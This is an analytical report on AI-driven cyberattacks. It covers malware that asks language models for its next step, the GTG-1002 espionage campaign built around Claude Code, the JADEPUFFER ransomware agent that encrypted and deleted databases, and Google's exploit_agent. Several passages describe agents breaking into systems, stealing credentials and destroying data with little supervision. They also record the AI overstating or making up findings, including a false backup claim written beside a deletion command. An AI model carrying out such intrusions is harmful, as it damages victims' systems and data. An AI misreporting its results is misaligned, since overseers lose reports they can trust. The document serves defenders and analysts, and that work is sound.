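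Deciding whether to steal now or secure a foothold first is a choice between objectives, so CLOSEDQUORUM passes the test. But a person wrote the options and fixed the final purpose, and three facts about a computer give the model little to reason from. A simple rule, such as always stealing first, might work about as well. Fetterman thinks the attacker deliberately reduces a phase of the attack to a few options that a model can handle.

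He also argues that it displaces effort, because the system takes over a whole phase of the attack, which no longer depends on a person's attention or working hours. Xakep notes that the program posts each decision and the models' reasons to a channel on the messaging service Discord before it acts. It doesn't wait for approval. An operator who was watching could presumably stop it by cancelling its access to the models, but one who was asleep would learn of the theft only afterwards. Even an operator with scruples would therefore be a weak check on the program.

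This describes what the program would do, because Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used it. The sample contained placeholders instead of access keys, so the researchers could not watch a complete run. They linked the developer to posts dating back to 2025 on criminal forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, they think the developer meant to offer the program as a service, with each customer's own keys built in. It is therefore probably a criminal's product, with no known customers or victims.

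### Depending on someone else's model

Ordinary malware carries its own commands. Malware that gets them from a remote model stops working properly when it doesn't receive a usable answer. The model may refuse the request, or its answer may arrive in a form the program can't use. The provider may also limit how many requests an account can make, or close the account, as Google did with the assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. CLOSEDQUORUM sleeps and tries again later if all four of its models fail in one of these ways. Fetterman, quoted in Decipher, says that autonomy "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure limitations".

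Wrong answers from the language model may be worse for the attacker than missing ones. PROMPTSTEAL ran whatever commands it received, so a faulty command could fail or do something unintended without the program or a person detecting it. A criminal typing the commands would see the error message and try again.

The requests also pass through the victim's network, where defenders can look for them. *Ransomware 3.0* recommends that organisations regulate outgoing requests to language models. This is harder than blocking a traditional command-and-control server, which has its own address that investigators can trace. Thousands of legitimate programs contact the same AI services every day, which gives the malware some cover, and a company that blocked those services would cut off its own staff. Talos therefore advises defenders to look for combinations of behaviour, such as an unfamiliar program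 that contacts several AI providers while reading stored passwords.

Closing the accounts that malware uses to reach a language model works best when those accounts belong to the attacker. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access to Hugging Face, and an attacker whose stolen key is disabled loses only that key. PROMPTSPY's operators can send new keys to copies of the malware already on victims' phones. QuietVault needs no key from the attacker because it uses tools the victim has installed. Running models on other people's accounts, known as LLMjacking, has become a criminal business in its own right.

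If the malware uses an open-weight model, no model provider can cut off its access. But the model has to run somewhere, and large models are too demanding for many ordinary computers. An operator can run one on his own server, but the malware then has to contact an address he controls, which defenders can block like any other command-and-control server. A small model on the victim's machine avoids both problems but is less capable. The university team's results suggest that modest models can handle the basic stages, at least in a laboratory.

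Google Threat Intelligence Group found that, as of February 2026, most criminals still struggled to develop their own models and relied on established ones. Its example was Xanthorox, a service that its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for crime. It actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and Google shut down the accounts and projects involved.

NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* summarises Google's report on exploit_agent, a system Google had found by November. The system looks for flaws in popular web applications, writes attacks on them and launches them without human involvement. It connects to both leading commercial models and local ones, so closing an account would not necessarily disable it. Google found it on an exposed test server that also held data stolen from victims. The operator is unknown,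 but a note in the settings was in Russian, and the targets were apparently French media, entertainment and education sites.

### How well has it worked?

The evidence behind Google's November 2025 announcement of "a new operational phase of AI abuse" is less dramatic than that description. Google listed five malware families and had seen three in operations: FruitShell, PROMPTSTEAL and QuietVault. FruitShell doesn't query a model. The two not seen in operations were PROMPTFLUX, which could not compromise anyone, and PromptLock, which the university had already publicly identified as its own.

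Google was more sceptical by February 2026, when its Threat Intelligence Group reported that experiments with AI-enabled malware in late 2025 had produced no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" and that financially motivated criminals had made no breakthroughs in developing AI tools. Google has an interest in making threats sound serious to its security customers, but also in playing down misuse of Gemini, so its general statements deserve some caution. The details about individual samples are more reliable, and they mostly support the sceptical view. None of the 2025 families clearly did anything that conventional malware could not have done.

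The malware discovered in 2026 weakens that case more by how it is designed than by what it has achieved. PROMPTSPY responds to what is on the screen, and CLOSEDQUORUM lets models select the next stage of an attack. Neither has a publicly confirmed victim, so the evidence that querying a model at runtime has helped anyone steal anything still comes mainly from two programs from 2025.

The larger operations of 2026 ran through frameworks on the attackers' own servers, and exploit_agent belongs with these. Operators have good reason to prefer this arrangement, because an agent on a server can keep a memory and work on hundreds of targets at once, and investigators don't get its instructions whenever a victim finds an infected file. Since criminals can hand more decisions to AI without querying a model from the victim's machine, the poor record of malware that does so is only weak evidence that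 they aren't handing more over.

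## How much of a campaign did the AI perform, and how much did it decide?

The best-known figure for how much attackers delegate to AI comes from GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company estimates that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That supports premise 1, that operators hand over more of the work than they used to. But premise 2 is about choices, and the estimate doesn't measure those.

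Anthropic has high confidence that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to Congress in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

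### Who did what in GTG-1002

The operators built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools, most of them open source. The framework split each attack into small jobs for several agents and kept a record of progress, so that work could resume after a break. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
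| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Entered each target and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel | Reviewed the findings |
| 3. Getting in | Found weaknesses, prepared attacks and carried them out | Approved the move to an active attack |
| 4. Spreading | Collected login details, worked out what each one opened and moved between systems | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
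| 5. Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented every phase | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

In one example from Anthropic, agents spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and using it to get in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a second example, agents spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

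Some of these approvals came late. In the first example, the agents had tested their attack on the target and confirmed that it worked before anyone reviewed it. In the second, they had already extracted account details and created a hidden account to get back in. An operator who refused at that point could have limited what the group took, but the agents had already tampered with the victim's systems.

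In a shorter post about the campaign, Anthropic estimates that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" here probably means the work against one target, because people supplied the roughly 30 targets themselves. If so, people made at most about 180 of these decisions across the operation. The true number is probably much lower, because most of the attacks failed and many probably ended before the later approvals.

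In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic described one of these reviews. After Claude listed a target's systems, a person had to review the list before Claude went on to the next step. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but he called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because it still needed a human operator.

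Anthropic's accounts differ on how much people directed the last step, the removal of data from the victims' systems. In November 2025 the company wrote that this happened with minimal human supervision. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that the agents had collected and compressed tens of thousands of records, but that a person directed the final download. The later account is more specific, so it is probably more reliable. It also describes the agents making real choices, such as what to examine next and how to adapt to systems they had not been told to expect.

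Anthropic admits that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details, which then didn't work, and presented public information as a major discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also make the agents' share of the work harder to interpret, because an hour spent producing a false result still counts as an hour of AI work.

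### What does the 80 to 90% measure?

Anthropic has described the figure in several ways. In its reports, the figure is a share of the "tactical work" or of "the campaign". In Graham's written testimony, it is a share of the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken testimony, a share of the work that previously required humans. Anthropic also puts the human contribution at 10 to 20% of "total effort".

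How much of a campaign an AI performed is a different quantity from how much it decided. If a figure for the AI's share of the work counts tasks, checking a password and approving an attack on a government agency each count as one. If it counts effort, the approval might count for less than the password check because it took less time. If it counts work that used to need people, it should leave out everything that ordinary hacking tools already did automatically.

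Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day.) No person can type that fast, so the pace is good evidence that software carried out the individual steps, but it is little help in determining who chose them. A person who starts an automatic scan also triggers more requests than they could type.

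The two timed examples don't explain the figure either. Measured by time, the agents' share was between about 86% and 99%, depending on which ends of the ranges apply. Anthropic may have chosen examples in which the agents did unusually well, or counted something other than time.

The 10 to 20% human share also seems to leave out building the framework. Graham describes that share as reviewing Claude's outputs and directing the models. But Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. Including that labour would lower the AI's share, though the effect would shrink with each new target because the operators could reuse the framework.

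Counting operations can also exaggerate how much the AI did. Suppose a man types one command and an ordinary scanning program checks 10,000 addresses. The software has performed 99.99% of the operations, and programs like this are decades old. If an agent issues the same command, crediting the AI with 10,000 operations would be misleading. It makes more sense to count the agent's use of the scanner as one operation, but Anthropic hasn't published its counting rule.

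Some later accounts make the figure sound like a measure of control. An article in Just Security calls the operation the first known large-scale cyber campaign "planned and executed primarily by an AI system". "Executed" is fair if Anthropic's estimate is right, but "planned" is much harder to defend, since people chose the targets, built the framework and decided when to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stays close to the original, attributing 80 to 90% of the effort to the AI, with people limited to critical decisions.

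### Action share and decision share

A campaign's action share is the fraction of its individual operations that the AI carried out. Its decision share is the fraction of course-setting choices that the AI made. Choosing a victim or switching to a different way of breaking in sets the campaign's course, but deciding which of two identical servers to examine first usually doesn't.

In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 operations, an agent performs 900, so its action share is 90%. The agent also makes 20 of the campaign's 25 course-setting choices, so its decision share is 80%. Both figures suggest that the agent is largely in charge.

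But the choices differ in importance. Suppose the five that people made were which organisation to attack, whether to break in, whether to enter the most sensitive system, what to steal and when to stop. To account for this, we can give each choice a weight for its consequences, meaning how much the outcome would have changed if the choice had gone the other way. The weighted decision share is then:

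weighted decision share = total weight of the AI's choices ÷ total weight of all choices

If the five human choices carry 60% of the weight, the agent's choices carry 40%. The average human choice then carries 12%, six times the agent's average of 2%. It would therefore be correct to report both that AI did 90% of the campaign and that people made most of the decisions by weight.

The weights are the weakest part of this calculation, because someone has to estimate what would have happened if each choice had been different. Later choices also depend on earlier ones. If the operator refuses to break in, none of the later choices arises, so an early decision can carry nearly all the weight. Analysts who disagree about the weights could at least publish them, so readers could see how much the result depends on them.

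Approvals are also hard to classify. When an agent recommends an attack and a person approves it, the agent has picked the option and the person has declined to stop it. The person is meaningfully deciding if he reads the recommendations and sometimes rejects them, but he contributes very little to the decision if he approves everything unread. In the invented example, suppose three of the five human choices were unread approvals and all five had equal weight. Counting those three as the agent's would raise its weighted share from 40% to 76%.

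In GTG-1002, most of the known human decisions after choosing the target were approvals. Two minutes is a short time to review up to four hours of technical work, though it may be enough for an expert with a good summary. Anthropic hasn't published how often the operators rejected a recommendation or changed the plan. Those figures would help show whether the operators were directing the campaign closely or approving the AI's recommendations as a formality.

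The agents also influenced the operators' decisions by choosing what to report. An operator can't approve an attack on a system that the agent failed to mention, and nobody records that omission as a choice. An operator who believes a false finding may also approve an attack he would otherwise have rejected.

Anthropic says Claude broke attacks into smaller jobs, but it also describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose own logic managed the move from one phase to the next. If the operators wrote that sequence into the system, they decided part of the campaign's course before it began. Those decisions count toward the human share, although making them isn't the same as directing the agents during the attack.

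We can't calculate a decision share for GTG-1002 because Anthropic has published an estimate of the human decisions per campaign, but not the number of comparable decisions the agents made. If people made five decisions and the agents made 20, the agents' share was 80%, as in the example, but if the agents made only five, it was 50%. The evidence suggests that the agents' action share was high and that their weighted decision share was lower, probably by a wide margin if the operators took their reviews seriously.

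### Who has the evidence?

To calculate an action share, investigators need logs of what the model did and traces from the victims' systems that reveal operations the model had no part in. To calculate a decision share, they need the operator's prompts, including any refusals and changes of plan. Timing helps with both, since a long gap before an approval suggests that someone read the recommendation, though they may have just been away. To set the weights, investigators also need to know what the attack did to the victim.

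No single organisation normally has all of this. The model's developer can see the prompts and the model's replies, so it is the outsider best placed to judge what the operator delegated. But it can't see commands the operator typed into another program, requests he sent to another company's model, or a conversation in which his boss told him to drop a target. That last decision might appear in the developer's logs only as the end of a session. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude.

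A company investigating a break-in can see which accounts the intruder used and which files left the network, regardless of whether the intruder used Claude, another model or no AI at all. But without the intruder's prompts, it usually can't tell which of these actions a person ordered.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and other research groups, divide the evidence similarly. Model and cloud providers can see an attack when it uses their services, and network operators can when it reaches their systems. The researchers list six basic questions that current detection methods are poorly equipped to answer. The first is which activity is agentic and which is human-directed.

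They also expect the problem to get worse as attackers spread their work across several models. Their examples include a campaign against the Mexican government in which attackers they don't identify used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could calculate the AI's full share of such a campaign from its own logs. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider has any logs.

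Investigators can sometimes infer from outside that attackers used AI. According to The Stack, the security company Volexity concluded with high confidence that UTA0388, a group thought to have links to China, was using language models. Volexity relied on a combination of signs, including nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the group's campaigns, and cautioned that no single sign could be conclusive. This method can show that attackers used a model, but it is much less useful for working out which decisions they left to it.

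The public record doesn't show how much the AI decided. MITRE's ATT&CK entry for GTG-1002 relies on Anthropic's account. It lists each technique the attackers used Claude for, but has no separate field for who made each decision. The most complete record of a campaign is usually on the operator's own servers, which is why the ARTEX installations that Check Point examined were so valuable.

Some evidence about the timing of GTG-1002's activity is already public. To support the attribution to China, Graham told Congress that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. Klein told CyberScoop that they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. If the agents also stopped at those times, they probably ran for hours rather than days without anyone reviewing their steps. That would fit the timed examples and suggest that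 the campaign often had to wait for people. The evidence is weak because the pattern may describe only when people logged in, but clearer office hours would make it harder to say that the campaign ran itself.

### What critics made of the report

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) notes that Anthropic didn't answer the outlet's requests for technical information. A commentary in SC Media added that the report didn't explain how Anthropic had attributed the campaign to China,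 and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements. Graham later repeated under oath that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI developers, and gave some of the reasons for the attribution. Sharing the indicators answers part of the criticism, since partners can check their own systems, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's account.

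Publishing indicators such as server addresses could have helped victims find an intruder, but it would not have shown whether a person or a model decided to attack. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for evidence more relevant to the campaign's autonomy: how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up, how reliable its results were and which tasks standard tools could have done. Anthropic has since added some detail, but it hasn't published figures that would answer her questions.

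Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic does have an interest in how people see the case, since an account of a model doing the work of ten hackers advertises the model's abilities. Graham also used the campaign in his testimony to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models.

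But the report also embarrassed Anthropic by disclosing that a hostile state had used its product to break into government agencies, and that the product had invented some results. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the account is false. That motive matters most for the percentage, because Anthropic has an interest in the estimate and didn't disclose how it was made. The admission about false findings deserves more trust because it makes the model look worse.

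The third group of doubts concerned novelty. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Beaumont says the attackers "aren't inventing something new". The article reports that many researchers compare AI to decades-old hacking tools, which were useful but did not make attacks much more severe. Graham conceded that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

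In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, agrees with critics that the attacks themselves were trivial, but thinks it new and significant that AI largely coordinated them. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security company Irregular, similarly argues that a general-purpose model with ordinary tools can cover much of an advanced intrusion team's workload. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, sees the campaign as a hybrid in which AI coordinated work under human direction. She finds the 90% figure hard to accept and thinks existing scripts could have been similarly efficient.

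Mitrokotsa's objection is strongest for scanning and password testing, which conventional programs can repeat indefinitely. It is weaker for cases where the agents encountered an unfamiliar system and changed their approach, because a programmer has to anticipate what a script will find. The frequency of these cases is therefore more informative than the share of actions the AI performed, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

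Dan Tentler, a security specialist who founded the Phobos Group, doubted the report for a different reason. He asked Ars Technica why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. But the 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how often it succeeded, and the attackers got plenty of nonsense too. The SC Media commentary estimates that the group compromised only about 10 to 17% of its targets. This limits what the campaign shows about the agents' skill, but without a comparable campaign run by people, we can't tell whether the AI made success more or less likely.

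### How do published scales compare?

Researchers have proposed several scales for grading autonomy. The one closest to this subject, from *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from Level 0, with no AI tools, to Level 5, where AI handles every cybersecurity task in all conditions without a person. *CAI Fluency* (2025) uses the same scale and describes the levels in between. At Level 3, a system can complete whole attack sequences in specific, well-defined situations. At Level 4, it is meant to cover the full process with minimal human intervention, but still requires oversight.

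GTG-1002 fits Level 4 best, because the framework covered every phase after the choice of target and people supervised it. Level 3 is also defensible, because the agents' results needed so much checking. Either grade is more cautious than "90% autonomous", which could be misread as nine-tenths of the way to Level 5. The levels are categories, and moving from Level 4 to Level 5 would remove the people who made the most consequential decisions.

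Other scales grade what the person does. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several, including one based on whether a person approves each action, can veto an action, or is informed after the system acts. GTG-1002 would get different grades at different moments, and a single grade for the whole campaign would hide this, just as a single percentage does. People approved the move to an active attack, but between approvals the agents took many actions that people learned about only from a summary, if at all.

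*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability from its autonomy, the degree to which it acts without its user's involvement. It recommends measuring autonomy by how much user involvement the agent requests. That works when a cooperative user is testing a product. For criminal incidents, it is better to measure what the operator actually did, because the framework may request approval that nobody reads, or its builder may have removed the approval step.

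*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) points out that most autonomy scales grade a system's design. It proposes grading the system's observable behaviour instead, which suits investigators better because they rarely have the design. But the behaviour recorded in a victim's logs can't reliably show which choices were the agent's and which were the operator's.

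Action share and decision share require much more evidence than these scales, but they can reveal differences within a level. For example, two Level 4 campaigns could have decision shares of 30% and 80%. A scale is more practical when investigators know only where in the campaign humans gave approval, as with GTG-1002. Neither approach supports a general conclusion about AI from one campaign. Even if nobody directed the criminal attack JADEPUFFER, a single success would fall well short of Level 5, which requires a system to work in all conditions.

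## Has a criminal attack run with nobody directing it?

In GTG-1002, people chose every target and approved the most consequential steps. Two cases from 2026 appear to go further. In July, Sysdig, which sells cloud security products, reported what it considered the first ransomware attack driven from start to finish by a language model. In November, Google said that hackers it did not identify had used exploit_agent to find software flaws and exploit them with no person involved.

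"Nobody directing it" could describe two situations. A person might pick a victim, start an agent and leave it unattended until it finishes, in which case the person still decided who was harmed. Or the agent might pick the victim too, with the operator supplying little more than the goal of making money. The evidence that agents worked unattended is fairly good in both cases, but the evidence that they chose their own victims is poor.

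### The JADEPUFFER attack

Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the attack's unidentified operator, apparently a criminal seeking a ransom. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, sets out what the company's researchers recorded. By function, the steps were:

1. **Getting in.** The agent used a known flaw in Langflow, a popular tool for building AI applications, to run its own code on a server open to the internet.
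2. **Searching.** It looked for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI and cloud services. It also copied the server's own database and tried default passwords on nearby systems.
3. **Staying.** It set the server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes.
4. **Moving to the main target.** It logged in to a separate company server with an administrator's password.
5. **Taking control.** It created its own administrator account and spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the machine underneath.
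6. **Encrypting.** It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, the settings that other programs depend on, then deleted the originals and left a ransom note.
7. **Deleting.** It erased whole databases.

The agent sent more than 600 separate payloads, or blocks of code. In the best-known sequence, its first login to the new administrator account failed. Twelve seconds later, it was testing two possible explanations at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it correctly, and the next login worked. Later, when one database couldn't be deleted because other data depended on it, the agent's next payload dealt with that dependency.

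None of the techniques was new. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, and the main target still used a security key that had been public since 2020. Success against such a neglected system is limited evidence of what the agent could do against a well-defended one.

### Was it really an AI?

Clark offers four lines of evidence that a language model did the work:

- The payloads were full of comments explaining each step, including which databases were most worth destroying. People rarely annotate code that they will use once and throw away, but language models do it by default.
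- The agent diagnosed and repaired failures faster than a person could.
- It acted on ordinary prose left on the server in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This happened in sessions weeks apart.
- The payment address in the ransom note may be a model's invention.

Together, the comments and the repairs make a good case that a model was choosing the steps as it went. The comments alone would be weak evidence, since a person could have asked a model for scripts in advance and run them later. But scripts written in advance can't respond so precisely to unexpected errors. A person could also paste an error message into a chatbot and run the reply within half a minute, though doing this for hundreds of payloads would be a strange way to work.

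These traces are much weaker evidence about supervision. An operator who watched the whole attack and saw no reason to intervene would have left the same traces as one who wasn't watching.

Several details in Clark's account suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy, though he doesn't call it one. He calls the prose "planted", mentions a file saved inside a "jail", and later reports that the attacker returned to the same vulnerable server. A decoy would explain how Sysdig recorded so much. It would also mean that the company saw the attack on the second server mainly through the commands the agent sent from the first.

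The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that neither the victim, the police nor other security firms had independently confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells products designed to detect this kind of attack.

### Why the extortion would probably have failed

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never stored it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying the ransom. That may be slightly too strong, because the agent could evidently see the results of its commands, so its logs might contain a copy of the key. But there is no evidence that the operator kept one.

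According to the ransom note, the agent had also encrypted customer data, but the code Clark published encrypts only the configuration records. The agent then deleted customer databases. A comment in that code described the data as already backed up to another server. Sysdig found no sign of a backup, and the server's address appeared nowhere else in the attack.

Claude made similar false claims in GTG-1002, but the operators could check its findings before approving the next step. Here the false claim about a backup was in the same block of code as the command to delete the data, so people had little chance to catch it.

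The payment address was just as odd. It matches an example that appears throughout the documentation for Bitcoin, and so presumably in the text that language models learn from. It is also a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions and whose owner moves every deposit on immediately. Clark gives two readings and says that Sysdig can't choose between them:

- The model reproduced the address from its training data, and the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send there.
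- The operator gave the agent a real wallet that he controls, and its address happens to match the example.

The second reading seems less likely. Two people can't in practice arrive at the same Bitcoin address by chance, so the operator would have to be whoever controls the wallet in the documentation. A third possibility, which Clark doesn't discuss, is that the operator pasted in the example as a placeholder and forgot to replace it.

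These failures are modest evidence that nobody competent was checking the agent's work. The operator might not have cared about the lost key, since a criminal can collect a ransom for data he can't restore. But he would presumably have cared about the address if it sent the ransom to a stranger. Still, people have written plenty of faulty ransomware, so the mistakes alone don't show that an agent was working unsupervised.

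### The operator comes back

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes a second attack on the same Langflow server in July. He attributes it to the same operator mainly because both ransom notes gave the same email address. Sysdig had already published the address, but an imitator would have gained little by sending victims to someone else's mailbox.

This time the agent tried to install a purpose-built program, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE. It encrypts about 180 file types, including those companies use to store trained AI models. Clark estimates that rebuilding one of these models would cost $75,000 to $500,000.

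The agent tried to download the program and failed. It then wrote and revised a series of scripts to run the program on the underlying machine another way, and reached a final version in under five and a half minutes. Clark treats this as a harder version of the 31-second repair. But he does not report a successful later download or a count of encrypted files, so the attack may have destroyed nothing.

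ENCFORGE avoided both defects that would have spoiled the first extortion attempt. It protected each encryption key so that the holder of a matching private key could recover it, and its note told victims to write for payment instructions instead of giving a Bitcoin address. Clark thinks the operator was putting effort into reusable tools between attacks. Labels in the commands also suggest that the operator was tracking this server as one of several targets.

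The changes suggest that someone looked at how the first attack had gone, or read Sysdig's report on it, and chose a better method. Clark doesn't establish whether a person or a model wrote the new program. If a person made these choices, that person was at least partly directing the second attack, even if he had ignored the first one while it ran.

### "No human directing it"

*AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) presented the first attack as one that an agent planned and executed with no human directing it. Clark has since rejected the strongest version of that claim, explaining in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* quotes him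 as saying that "a human still set up and pointed the operation".

It isn't clear how Clark knows this. His original report states that Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions. It also states that the origin of the database server's administrator password is unknown, because the researchers never saw the agent find it. But Financial Express reports that a person obtained the password in an earlier break-in and gave it to the agent. Neither article explains what Sysdig learned in between. A person may well have supplied the password, but an earlier run of the agent could also have found it somewhere Sysdig wasn't watching.

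Sysdig doesn't seem to dispute that there was an operator. Clark's second report describes the first attack as proof of what happens when a human points an agent at a target. In August, two Sysdig researchers appeared on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *JADEPUFFER* (2026), and the episode notes list the threat actor's direction among the things the researchers identified.

Aaron Walton, a threat intelligence analyst at the security vendor Expel, thinks the name JADEPUFFER has added to the confusion. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, he points out that Sysdig gave the name to the operator, but people now use it for the agent. Clark sometimes does this too. In his second report, he describes JADEPUFFER as both upgrading its tools between attacks and writing scripts during one. The agent clearly wrote the scripts, but a person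 may have decided to upgrade the tools.

Walton also argues that a human operator directed the model, so it was not operating on its own. If a person chose the victim, then a person did direct the start of the attack, but that doesn't show that anyone made decisions while it was running.

A person could have approved the encryption. After the agent finished looking for a way into the underlying machine, it wrote a marker to show that the task was complete, and only then began encrypting. Clark interprets the marker as an agent signalling that it was ready to proceed. The signal might have been for the framework, another agent, or a person who then gave the order to encrypt. The length of the pause between the marker and the encryption would help to settle this, but Clark doesn't give it.

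The operator's prompts would be even better evidence, but Sysdig doesn't have them and hasn't identified the model. Financial Express reports that Microsoft researchers suspect it was open-weight. If it ran on the operator's own machines, no AI provider has the prompts either.

Most likely, a person chose the victim, or at least directed the agent to attack it, and then left the agent to work with little or no supervision. If so, the agent probably made a larger share of the decisions than in GTG-1002, since nobody is known to have approved the encryption or the deletions. But if the operator's instructions listed each stage in advance, the agent decided much less than its conduct suggests.

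### What exploit_agent automated

Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, alongside stolen data. The system exploits a familiar weakness in software updates. When a developer releases a fix, anyone can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, and systems without the update remain open to attack.

That comparison used to take a skilled person a long time. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, exploit_agent did it continuously for widely used software. It inferred what each update had fixed, drafted an attack on the flaw and launched it. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* adds that the launch needed no human approval or further instructions. In GTG-1002, a person had to approve the move to an active attack. exploit_agent removed that step, which was one of the main points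 at which somebody could have refused.

The published evidence supports a narrower claim than Otto's article, which presents this as an attack run by AI with no human involved at any stage. ENTER.CO's *Ataques con agentes de IA* limits that claim to the steps from comparing code to launching the attack. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords, keeping access and removing rival attackers' tools. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* says these "could support" the later stages, which doesn't establish that agents ran them unattended.

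It is also unclear how often the system succeeded. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that hackers had used language models to find flaws, write the attacks and gain unauthorised access to organisations, which implies that at least some break-ins succeeded. But Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that Google published neither a verified list of victims nor a total. The stolen data shows that at least one break-in occurred, but not which thefts the automated sequence made possible.

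Many of its attacks may have failed. Google found that AI-written attack code often doesn't work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. exploit_agent didn't write these, but when a system launches its own code without review, nobody discards the failures. Google's researchers, quoted in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, also think such frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", meaning that they work faster but are easier to notice.

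There are also signs of a person behind the system. Somebody configured the continuous comparison of code and connected the models. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates* translates a Russian comment in the settings file, an instruction to enter the access keys there personally and "not in the chat". This sounds like advice from an AI assistant to the person it was helping to build the software. If so, the operator had help with the programming but still had to connect the models by hand. The comment is weak evidence of nationality, as Cybersecurity360 also cautions.

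The choice of victims also suggests human involvement. The system apparently favoured French websites, and a search for unpatched software alone would not obviously produce that pattern, so a person probably set the preference. Google hasn't published the instructions that would confirm this.

### More harm, less proof of autonomy

In August 2026, an unidentified attacker took over more than 440 servers in 48 countries through two flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and businesses use to manage printing. The attacks began four days after the flaws became public. At 12 victims, the attacker gained control of the whole network, in one case within five minutes. Clubic reported these findings, which come from GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attacks across the internet.

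The attacker probably used AI to develop and test the attacks and to compile a list of targets. But Cybersecurity360 points out that an attack's speed doesn't prove that a model carried out every stage. The harm done by the PaperCut campaign is well documented, but its degree of autonomy is unknown. The automatic sequence in exploit_agent is also well documented, but not how much harm it did.

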